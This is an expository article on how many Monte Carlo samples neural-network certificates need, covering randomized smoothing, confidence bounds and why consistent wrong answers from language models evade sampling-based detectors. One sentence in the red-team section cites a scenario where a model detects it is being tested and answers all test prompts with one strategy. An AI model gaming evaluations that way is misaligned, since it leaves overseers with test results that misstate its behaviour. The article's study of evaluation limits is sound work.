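# Deciding how many Monte Carlo samples a neural network certificate needs, and what Bayesian neural networks contribute

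## What a sampling-based certificate promises and how many samples it needs

A sampling-based certificate guarantees, with a stated confidence such as 95% or 99.9%, that a neural network's failure rate is no higher than some limit. To calculate the limit, a tester runs the network many times under random conditions and counts the failures. The guarantee can't be certain because an unlucky set of runs can make the failure rate look too low. The method only requires running the network and assumes nothing about its architecture, so it works for very large networks.

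The main alternative to sampling is formal verification, in which a solver program proves that a property holds for every input in some region. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under risk regulation, contrasts this absolute proof with sampling, which leaves a small chance that the true failure rate exceeds the certified limit. Regulators have to explicitly allow for that chance.

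Too few samples give a weak guarantee or none, while taking more than necessary wastes computation. Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution instead of having single values, produce a spread of outputs for the same input, and that spread might show where more samples would help. Judging whether it does requires distinguishing how precisely a quantity has been estimated from how much the training data determine the right answer.

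### What varies from run to run

Most neural networks are deterministic once trained. Their weights stay fixed and no step is random, so the same input always gives the same output. Sampling therefore needs a source of randomness. Statisticians call each random run a Monte Carlo sample, or draw.

The randomness can come from the input or the weights. An input-noise draw keeps the weights and adds a random disturbance to the photograph, while a weight draw keeps the photograph and picks a new set of weights from a distribution. Generative models add their own randomness. A language model usually samples each next word, so it may give different answers to the same prompt. The test case can also be random. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, as a probability distribution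 and samples test scenarios from it.

The choice of what to sample determines what the certificate covers. A bound from noisy copies of one photograph holds only for that photograph and that kind of noise. If the samples are random road scenarios, the bound holds for the average over the scenario distribution, so a system could pass while failing every time in some rare kind of scenario.

Whatever varies between draws, the quantity to estimate is the failure probability $p$, the share of draws that would fail if one could make infinitely many. After $n$ draws with $k$ failures, the natural estimate is $k/n$, and the gap between $k/n$ and $p$ is the sampling error. This error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many draws. The error level $\alpha$ is the chance one is willing to take that the procedure yields a false guarantee,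 so $\alpha = 0.05$ corresponds to 95% confidence. That chance applies to the procedure, and a confidence interval offers no guarantee about any individual estimate after the fact, as Voráček (2024) notes in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*.

Sampling error is only one source of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which is why someone who knows for certain that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether a coin is fair after seeing only three tosses, and recording more tosses would reduce it. If someone fits a computer model to those three tosses and runs it 100,000 times to find out how often it predicts heads, the runs estimate that frequency very precisely but add no evidence about the coin.

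These are the usual definitions, and *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, gives similar ones. But the same paper notes that measuring an extra feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) says more generally that the split depends on the class of models, because a richer model may explain what another model treats as noise.

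*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the other half of the definition. Its proof uses a hidden yes-or-no fact that fully determines the answer, so the uncertainty is not randomness in the outcome. No amount of ordinary training data reduces that uncertainty, but a single observation of a different kind resolves it. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty estimates for language-model agents, shows that two definitions can rank the same simple case as maximally or minimally uncertain, because one counts disagreement among plausible models and the other counts how many models remain plausible. All of these definitions still agree on the point that matters for counting draws, which is that running a finished model more times does not change its epistemic uncertainty.

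### Randomized smoothing

The best-studied certificate of this sort is randomized smoothing. It deals with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form.

Start with any classifier $f$. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of an image $x$, classify the noisy copy, and repeat. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

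$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of that winning class. If $p_A$ is above one half, then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within the distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

of $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.841 into 1 and 0.977 into 2. An image on which 84.1% of the noisy copies agree therefore has a radius of one $\sigma$. Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change; a length of 1.0 could mean one pixel changed by its full range of 255 steps, or a thousand pixels changed by 8 steps each.

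The proof considers an image shifted by some $\delta$. Its cloud of noisy copies shifts with it but still overlaps the old cloud. We know only that $f$ returns the winning class on a share $p_A$ of the old cloud. Among all classifiers with that property, the one that does worst on the new cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, with the winning class entirely on the side away from the shift. Its share after the shift is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|$ is below $R$. The result is also tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger ball from $p_A$ alone.

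A larger $\sigma$ increases the radius for a given $p_A$, but it also obscures the image. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) note in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* that more noise may strengthen the certificate or may lower accuracy and $p_A$. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of images correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

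No one can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it by sampling in two stages. It first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent class as its guess at the winner. Then it classifies 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many fall in the guessed class, and computes a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, which goes into the formula for $R$. The second stage needs fresh copies because the guessed class may have won the first stage partly by luck, and reusing those copies would bias the estimate upward. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains, so a wrong guess in the first stage usually leads to an abstention and seldom to a false certificate.

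With $\alpha = 0.001$, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each image. Over the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most 0.5.

Voráček calls these settings, 100,000 draws at $\alpha = 0.001$, the standard practice. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same two-stage procedure to protect perceptual hashes, the image fingerprints that let software recognise a known picture after small edits. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to text and images together, certifying safety filters that have to flag an unsafe combination of prompt and picture. Such a filter can flag an input once the share of "unsafe" votes passes a low threshold $\tau$, without requiring a majority. For the image part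 alone, the radius becomes $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau))$. Setting $\tau = 0.1$ makes the radius about $1.28\sigma$ larger than under a majority vote, but the filter then acts on weaker evidence.

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that the usual test set of 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours at that pace. They say it takes this long because the method estimates $p_A$ from scratch for every image.

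The certificate applies to $g$, not the original network $f$, and it guarantees only that the answer is stable, so the answer may still be wrong. A side experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows the difference between stability and correctness. They asked only for the winning class, without a radius, and let the procedure abstain when the vote was too close to call. The table gives the results on ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$.

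| Draws per image | Right class | Wrong class | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

In nearly all the wrong cases, the draws had correctly identified the class that $g$ outputs, but that class was wrong. Taking a hundred times as many samples turned nearly all the abstentions into answers, most of which were wrong. The extra draws removed the doubt about what the smoothed classifier outputs but could not improve the classifier itself.

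### Counting runs when nothing fails

The simplest count assumes that every run goes well. If a system fails with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose the aim is to show that $p$ is below some limit $p_0$. The most dangerous system to let through is one that sits right at the limit, and it should pass with probability at most $\alpha$. Setting $(1-p_0)^n \le \alpha$ and solving for $n$ gives

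$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p_0)}.$$

| Limit on the failure probability | Failure-free runs for 95% confidence | Failure-free runs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 6.9 million |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 6.9 billion |

Cutting the error level by a factor of fifty little more than doubles the number of runs needed, while making the limit $p_0$ ten times smaller requires ten times as many. For 95% confidence, the formula gives about $3/p_0$ runs. Medical statisticians know this as the rule of three. If none of $n$ patients has a side effect, its rate is probably below $3/n$.

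Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to red-team benchmarks, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers from a language model. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts, more than the 299 needed, so if no answer is harmful, the result can support the claim that the harm rate is below 1%. By the formula above, 520 harmless answers lower the limit only to about 0.57%.

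Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's belief about a model's harm rate. A clean run through all 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so it is hardly evidence for the lower rate. The paper audits eight evaluation suites and finds them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

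The zero-failure count is the minimum number of runs, and it is a poor plan for most real systems. If the limit is 0.1% and the system's true failure rate is 0.05%, the chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure is only about 22%. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would fail the test about one time in four. The tester can permit some failures, provided that the permitted number and the run count are fixed before testing starts. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, permitting one failure raises the required number of runs from 299 to 473, and permitting two raises it to 628.

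*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* plans for this situation, with a true rate near $p_0/2$, and adds a second error level for the chance of rejecting a good system. Under the usual normal approximation, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing require about $20/p_0$ samples. For a limit of 0.1%, that means about 20,000 scenarios, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure formula. Each scenario needs a label for the correct behaviour, and the paper recommends generating tests in simulation because collecting so many labelled cases takes so long.

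All these numbers assume that the trials are independent and that the test cases resemble what the system will meet in use, and no formula can check either assumption. Three hundred rewordings of a single prompt are far from three hundred independent trials. Kaur notes a worse case, in which a model detects a test and adopts one strategy for all of it, so that hundreds of answers amount to something closer to a single observation. The numbers also depend on what counts as a failure. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises $p$, so a benchmark of ordinary size may be able to measure a harm that was previously too rare.

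### The Clopper–Pearson interval and its ceiling

When the draws disagree, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934 and is computed directly from the binomial distribution. Randomized smoothing needs only its lower end. Suppose $k$ of $n$ noisy copies fall in the guessed class. For each candidate value of $p_A$, one can compute the chance that $k$ or more copies would fall there. The lower bound is the value of $p_A$ below which that chance is no more than $\alpha$. Smaller values are ruled out because they make a count this high too unlikely. In practice, software computes the bound as the $\alpha$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$.

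The extreme case is instructive. If all $n$ copies agree, the chance of that outcome is $p_A^n$, and the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. This is the zero-failure formula again, with "the vote goes to another class" in the role of a failure. It means that the radius has a ceiling,

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right),$$

which depends only on the noise level, the error level and the number of draws. A network that returned the same class for every conceivable image would have an infinite true radius and would still get no more than $R_{\max}$. The next table sets the ceiling at $\alpha = 0.001$ beside an image on which 99% of the copies agree.

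| Draws | Radius if all copies agree | Radius if 99% of copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
| No sampling error | unlimited | 2.33σ |

The ceiling on the certified radius rises very slowly with the number of samples. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of $4\sigma$ takes on the order of 100,000 samples, and the formula gives about 218,000. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the ceiling for 100,000 samples is about 1.9, so in their results the share of ImageNet pictures with a correct and certified answer falls from 29% at a radius of 1.5 to zero at a radius of 2. Some of those pictures may well be robust at 2, but 100,000 samples are too few to show it.

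For the image with 99% agreement, going from 100 to 1,000 draws adds a good deal to the certified radius. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds $0.08\sigma$, and further sampling can add at most another $0.04\sigma$. The same 90,000 extra draws therefore increase the radius much more on one image than on the other. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives approximations for how the average certified radius depends on $n$ and applies them to models that take both images and text.

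The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than it needs to be, so Voráček objects to the common textbook practice of calling it exact. With $n$ draws there are only $n+1$ possible counts, and so only $n+1$ possible intervals, which cannot give an error rate of exactly $\alpha$ for every value of $p$. At 100 draws and $\alpha = 0.001$, for example, the interval contains every value above 0.93 whatever the outcome, so the error rate for those values is zero instead of 0.1%. Voráček adds a random number to the calculation, which smooths out the steps between neighbouring counts and brings the error rate to exactly $\alpha$. The gain is largest when $p$ is near 1, where the ordinary interval is most conservative.

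### The price of being near a threshold

Often nobody needs the value of $p$ itself. The question is on which side of a line it lies: whether the failure rate is below the limit, or whether $p_A$ is high enough for a given radius. Hoeffding's inequality gives the cost in a form that one can work out by hand. For $n$ independent draws with values between 0 and 1, the chance that their average overshoots the true mean by a gap $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and the same holds for undershooting. If $p$ lies a distance $\varepsilon$ from the line, the average ends up on the wrong side with probability at most $\alpha$ once

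$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.001$, a gap of 0.1 takes 346 draws, a gap of 0.01 takes 34,539, and a gap of 0.001 takes about 3.5 million. Voráček instead fixes the number of draws and calculates the chance of a wrong verdict. If the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, 1,000 draws already reduce that chance to about two in a billion, so the other 99,000 draws in the standard setting are unnecessary.

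A real certificate needs more draws than this because the person computing it does not know the gap. The lower confidence bound has to exceed the threshold, and unlucky draws can keep it from doing so even when the certificate would be correct. Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many draws to hold both the chance of a false certificate and the chance of missing a true one at 0.1%: 1,382 for a gap of 0.1 and 138,156 for a gap of 0.01. The number of draws still grows with the inverse square of the gap.

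In randomized smoothing, the radius sets the threshold. Certifying a radius of one $\sigma$ means showing that $p_A$ is above 0.841. Two images that both meet this condition, with the same network and the same noise, can need very different numbers of draws. An image with $p_A = 0.95$ is 0.109 above the threshold, and the basic formula gives 293 draws. An image with $p_A = 0.85$ is less than 0.009 above it and needs about 46,000.

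Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it allows for the largest variance that draws between 0 and 1 can have. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. According to Voráček, the width of a good interval shrinks like $\sqrt{p(1-p)\ln(1/\alpha)/n}$ when both outcomes are common, and like $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$, which is much faster, when one is rare. For the image with $p_A = 0.85$, taking the variance into account reduces the number of draws needed from 46,000 to roughly 17,000.

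The difference is large when failures are rare. To show at 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, Hoeffding's inequality requires 14,979 runs without a failure, about fifty times the 299 required by the exact calculation. *Bounding the Black Box* bases its certificates on Hoeffding's inequality and acknowledges that developers may therefore have to retrain or give up systems that are in fact safe enough. This seems avoidable for a yes-or-no failure count, since the Clopper–Pearson bound can be used instead without further assumptions.

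So the number of draws needed depends on the variance and on the distance to the line, and both depend on $p$, which the draws are meant to estimate. Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024) met this circular problem in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, where they plan experiments on a fuel-injection system whose pressure must not exceed a limit. They fit a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, to the measurements so far. Each draw from it is one possible course of the pressure along a planned path, and the share of draws that exceed the limit estimates the risk of that path.

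A clearly unsafe path needs few draws because its estimated risk is far above the permitted risk. A very safe path also needs relatively few because its estimate hardly varies, though certifying it by simple counting always takes at least as many draws as the zero-failure formula requires. For paths in between, the number of draws needed grows without bound as the true risk approaches the permitted risk. As they remark, nobody knows in advance which kind a given path is.

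One way around the problem is to use a fixed budget of 100,000 draws for every input. This wastes most of the draws on easy inputs and is still too few for the hardest. Voráček describes a case in which ten draws would have shown that an image could not be certified. The tester cannot simply stop when the count looks good, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for one look at a sample size fixed beforehand. Stopping early requires a different kind of bound. It would help to have some sign, after a handful of runs, of how close an input is to the threshold and how much its outputs will vary.

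## Why near-identical outputs do not show whether more samples are needed

An average over $n$ runs has a typical error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the outputs, so outputs that vary widely need more runs than outputs that hardly vary. This suggests calculating $s/\sqrt{n}$ from the outputs so far after each run and stopping once it falls below a chosen tolerance.

The rule fails when a deterministic network gets the same input every time. The second run reproduces the first, so the sample variance is zero and the rule stops sampling after two runs, the minimum needed to calculate a variance.

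It stops there on every input, however good or bad the answer is. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a one-pixel change. Ten runs would give "red" every time on the original photograph and "green" every time on the altered one. A picture unlike anything in the training data would also get the same label ten times, although that label might be little better than a guess.

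The variance of zero is correct. One run determines exactly what this network outputs for this input, so further runs are unnecessary for finding that out. But the zero is not evidence that the training data determine the answer. If a second network, trained from different starting weights, fits the same data equally well, the two may still disagree on an unfamiliar picture. Rerunning the first network would not reveal this, because its variance would be zero whether a thousand such networks all agreed or split evenly.

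### What a fixed network can still show

The argument applies only while the input stays the same. In randomized smoothing, noise added to the input makes the outputs vary. That variation helps determine how many noise draws are needed, even without a Bayesian neural network, because the certificate depends on the vote share under the same noise. If the radius requires a share above 0.841, a first batch in which 98 of 100 noisy copies agree is encouraging, but one in which only 86 agree is close enough to the threshold that many more draws are needed.

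Varying the input does not change the weights, so a network that is wrong throughout the neighbourhood of an image will be wrong on nearly all the noisy copies. Similarly, rewording a question to a language model can expose only the errors that depend on wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that an equivalent phrasing corrects from those that recur under every phrasing.

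A single run also provides a graded score. Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. A top score of 0.55 rather than 0.99 is often a useful warning. But the score comes from one set of weights. In the simplest two-class case it is $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$, which approaches 1 as $x$ moves away from the decision boundary in the direction of $w$, even if no training examples lie there. Another set of weights with a slightly rotated boundary could fit the data just as well and give the same distant point a score near 0.

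### Early agreement among few draws

The first few draws from a model with a random step may agree by luck. If 10% of draws would differ from the most common answer, ten draws will all match that answer about 35% of the time. When $n$ draws all match an answer named beforehand, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of $1-\alpha^{1/n}$ on the disagreement rate.

| Draws, all in agreement | Disagreement rate still possible at 95% confidence |
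|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

A disagreement rate of 26% corresponds to a variance of 0.19, not far below the maximum of 0.25. After ten identical draws, a rule that uses the sample variance would estimate this variance as zero.

Small samples understate other measures of spread too. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for 175 problems. It measured the entropy of the programs' behaviours, which is zero when all the programs behave alike and grows as they spread over more behaviours. The entropy was 1.22 with 5 samples per problem and 2.23 with 30, and grew much more slowly after that. Five samples can show at most five behaviours, so the model's outputs looked less varied than they were. Drawing more samples corrects this, because the problem is only sampling error.

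### Repeated wrong answers from language models

More draws do not help when a language model keeps giving the same wrong answer. One cause of repetition is a setting called temperature. The model gives each possible next word $i$ a score $l_i$, and the sampler converts the scores into probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two candidate words and their scores differ by 1. At $T=1$ the favourite has a probability of 73%, and ten draws all land on it about 4% of the time. At $T=0.5$ those figures are 88% and 28%, and at $T=0.1$ ten draws agree 99.95% of the time. The weights are the same throughout.

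*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that the entropy of the next word approaches zero as the temperature does. This happens whatever the model has learned, provided one word has the highest score. In *HACK* (2025), even more hallucinations (fluent but false answers) looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Raising the temperature does not fully solve the problem, because it adds noise unrelated to the model's uncertainty, according to *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026). That paper used an entropy signal to separate more accurate from less accurate reasoning at four temperatures between 0.3 and 1.0. The accuracy gap ranged from 14 to 23 percentage points, with no steady trend across temperatures.

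The best-known detector built on repeated sampling is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Ten wordings of "Paris" give an entropy of zero, and an even split between two cities gives one bit with a base-2 logarithm.

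Farquhar and colleagues score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. It is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, and they state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

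Consistent errors are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) ran a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters ten times on each question of a reading test, and all ten outputs were identical in about 12% of the model's hallucinations. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions on which a model's default answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. On science questions, semantic entropy detected a Llama 3.1 model's varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its repeated errors with an AUROC of only 0.46.

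Part of that drop follows from the selection, because answers chosen for complete agreement have almost no entropy. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations also did worse on the repeated errors, with 0.79 instead of 0.92, which is more telling. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did not select for agreement, and semantic entropy still reached only 0.58 with five samples per question on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

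Larger models do not seem to make fewer repeated errors. Tan and colleagues compared nine models of different sizes and found that varying errors became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, 50 for each question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Fifty draws are enough to show what the model usually answers, so sampling error cannot explain these wrong majorities. The data come from 53 participants in a university course who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version. Ding repeated the comparison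 between gpt-4.1 and the smaller gpt-4.1-mini on 48 questions with a fixed version. The larger model again had higher agreement, but the two models' accuracy was identical.

Agreement is still some evidence of correctness. In Ding's data, the two correlate positively in every comparison, though weakly. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that high-agreement answers are correct between 42% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and test. This range is too wide to infer the probability that an answer is correct from its level of agreement.

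When a language model reasons before answering, its wrong answers are more often identical. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. Each model answered every problem eight times, and the paper measures the chance that two of its wrong answers to a problem are identical. If five answers are wrong, three of them "12" and two "15", that chance is $(3\cdot2+2\cdot1)/(5\cdot4)=0.4$. Reasoning raised it in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of math problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems with fewer than half the answers correct fell from 37% to 14% on average, so majority voting lost little overall.

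Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, took five answers per law school admission test question from eight reasoning models and concluded that the strongest models' errors are deterministic, so closing the gap requires better reasoning, not more samples. The results only partly support this. GPT-5's first answers to 1,037 questions were 97.3% correct, which leaves about 28 errors. A majority vote over five answers corrected 18 of them, so more samples fixed most of the errors, but about ten remained.

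Some methods try to reveal the hidden disagreement. Li and colleagues trained models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer. The trained models varied their wording on all questions but varied their meaning mainly when they were wrong. The better of two such methods modestly raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for the Llama 3 model on the reading test, from 0.71 to 0.76. Semantic entropy still misses any error that the model repeats with the same meaning in every sample.

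Asking a different model provides some of the missing information. Tan and colleagues report that when one Qwen model consistently repeated an error on a question, a larger Llama model repeated the same error only 9.6% of the time. As with the two networks and the unfamiliar picture, each model's own answers are consistent, and only comparing the models reveals that the answer is in doubt. But different models' errors are not independent. Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain, at least among the smaller models.

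### A fair coin and an unknown coin

Suppose a network does express doubt by giving two answers a probability of 0.5 each. The doubt could be of either kind. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does someone who knows only that the coin has either two heads or two tails. A prediction about a single outcome, called a marginal prediction, therefore does not show which kind of doubt is present.

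A joint prediction, which covers two tosses together, can distinguish the fair coin from the trick coin. For the fair coin, each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 0.25. For the trick coin, two heads and two tails have a probability of 0.5 each, and mixed pairs are impossible. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives an equivalent example with a drawing that people might label "rabbit" or "duck". If people really are divided, the network can't use one person's label to predict the next person's. If the network lacks data, it can predict that the second label will match the first.

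The difference has an exact size. Let $\theta$ be the unknown chance of heads. For a given $\theta$ the tosses are independent, so both come up heads with probability $\theta^2$. Averaging over everything $\theta$ might be gives

$$P(\text{two heads}) - P(\text{heads})^2 = E[\theta^2] - E[\theta]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The left side contains only predictions about outcomes, and the right side is the epistemic uncertainty about the coin, expressed as a variance.

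| What one knows about the coin | Chance of heads | Chance of heads after seeing one head | Variance of $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Every value of $\theta$ is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| It has two heads or two tails | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Sampling labels repeatedly from an ordinary network does not recover this information. Each draw comes independently from the same marginal prediction, so pairs of draws always look like tosses of a fair coin, even if the network was trained on very little data.

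The distinction matters for decisions. A network might sort 100 nearly identical parts and give each a 50% chance of being defective. If defects occur at random, inspecting one part reveals nothing about the rest, but if they all result from one shared property that the network has not learned to recognise, inspecting one part shows whether the other 99 are defective. Osband and colleagues prove more generally that nearly optimal marginal predictions can lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas sufficiently good joint predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions in any problem of the type they consider.

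To obtain joint predictions, they give the network a second input $z$, drawn at random. The network's output for an image $x$ is $f(x,z)$, and the joint prediction for two labels averages their product over $z$:

$$P(y_1,y_2) = \int P(dz)\; P(y_1\mid x,z)\,P(y_2\mid x,z).$$

If the output does not change with $z$, the formula reduces to the fair coin. If half the values of $z$ give "rabbit" and the other half give "duck", it reduces to the trick coin. The formula also describes a Bayesian neural network, where $z$ is a random draw of the weights.

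Their own design, the epinet, is a small network attached to an ordinary one. Part of it is random and never trained, so the outputs vary with $z$ at the start of training. Training adjusts the rest so that the outputs fit the data for all likely values of $z$. On ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than 100 separately trained networks combined, with fewer parameters than two of them. Its classification accuracy hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement.

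### Training a model on pairs of answers

The epinet learns from one label per image, so its spread partly reflects how the designer chose the random part. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) argues that an assumption like this is unavoidable with one answer per question. It proposes collecting two independent answers to each question, for example from two people who label the same image, and training a model to predict both.

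The model predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. They compare this to a student who copies from a neighbour. An expert gains nothing by copying, because one more answer from the same population adds nothing to what the expert already knows about it. A model that lacks knowledge can improve its second prediction by looking at the first answer. The change therefore measures the gap in its knowledge. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, the estimated variance is

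$$V(y\mid x) = p_1(y\mid x)\,\big[\,p_2(y\mid y,x) - p_1(y\mid x)\,\big],$$

where $p_1$ is the first prediction and $p_2$ the prediction after seeing $y$ once. Putting in the middle row of the coin table gives $0.5\times(0.67-0.5)$, or about 0.083, as it should. Nobody has to draw repeated samples to compute $V$, since the model only has to score the same answer twice.

Johnson and colleagues prove that $V$ equals the average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, meaning that pairs it gives a 30% probability occur 30% of the time. The gap therefore exceeds $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ for at most a fraction $\beta$ of inputs. With $V=0.0005$ and $\beta=0.05$, the true probability is within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 95% of such inputs. This does not guarantee that the prediction is that close for any particular input.

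The experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by more than 50 people, so the true division of opinion is known quite well. A second version of the task added extra classes and scrambled pixels to make learning harder. The table compares each method's prediction of its own squared error with its actual squared error.

| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
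|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, network with a Gaussian process layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks agreed just as closely on the harder task, although their error nearly tripled. Agreement among separately trained networks can therefore be as misleading as agreement among runs of one network. The epinet predicted more error on the harder task but underestimated its error on both tasks. This is consistent with the ImageNet result, which ranked methods by their joint predictions and did not check whether predicted variance matched actual error.

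The method also works for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of $\pi$, with early digits appearing more often than late ones. They define a confidence score as the probability the model gives a statement before seeing it, divided by the probability it gives the same statement afterwards. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the statement that the digit is even scored 0.53 and a statement spelling it "seven" scored 0.09. These are close to the chances of a pure guess being right, which are about 0.5 and 0.1. Other statements had less accurate scores, such as 0.29 for "That's the number six".

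The raw probability of a statement would not show this, since a true statement can be improbable just because a reply can be phrased in many other ways. Dividing by the second probability removes the effect of phrasing. In theory the score cannot exceed 1, but the trained model occasionally gave malformed statements scores of 10,000 or more because its predictions of pairs were not perfectly calibrated.

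Many datasets also lack pairs of answers, and the two answers in a pair have to be independent. Even with independent pairs, the model learns how the people who supplied the answers respond. If nearly all of them share a misconception, the first wrong answer will not change the model's prediction of the second, and the estimated variance will be close to zero.

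## Stopping rules when the input is perturbed

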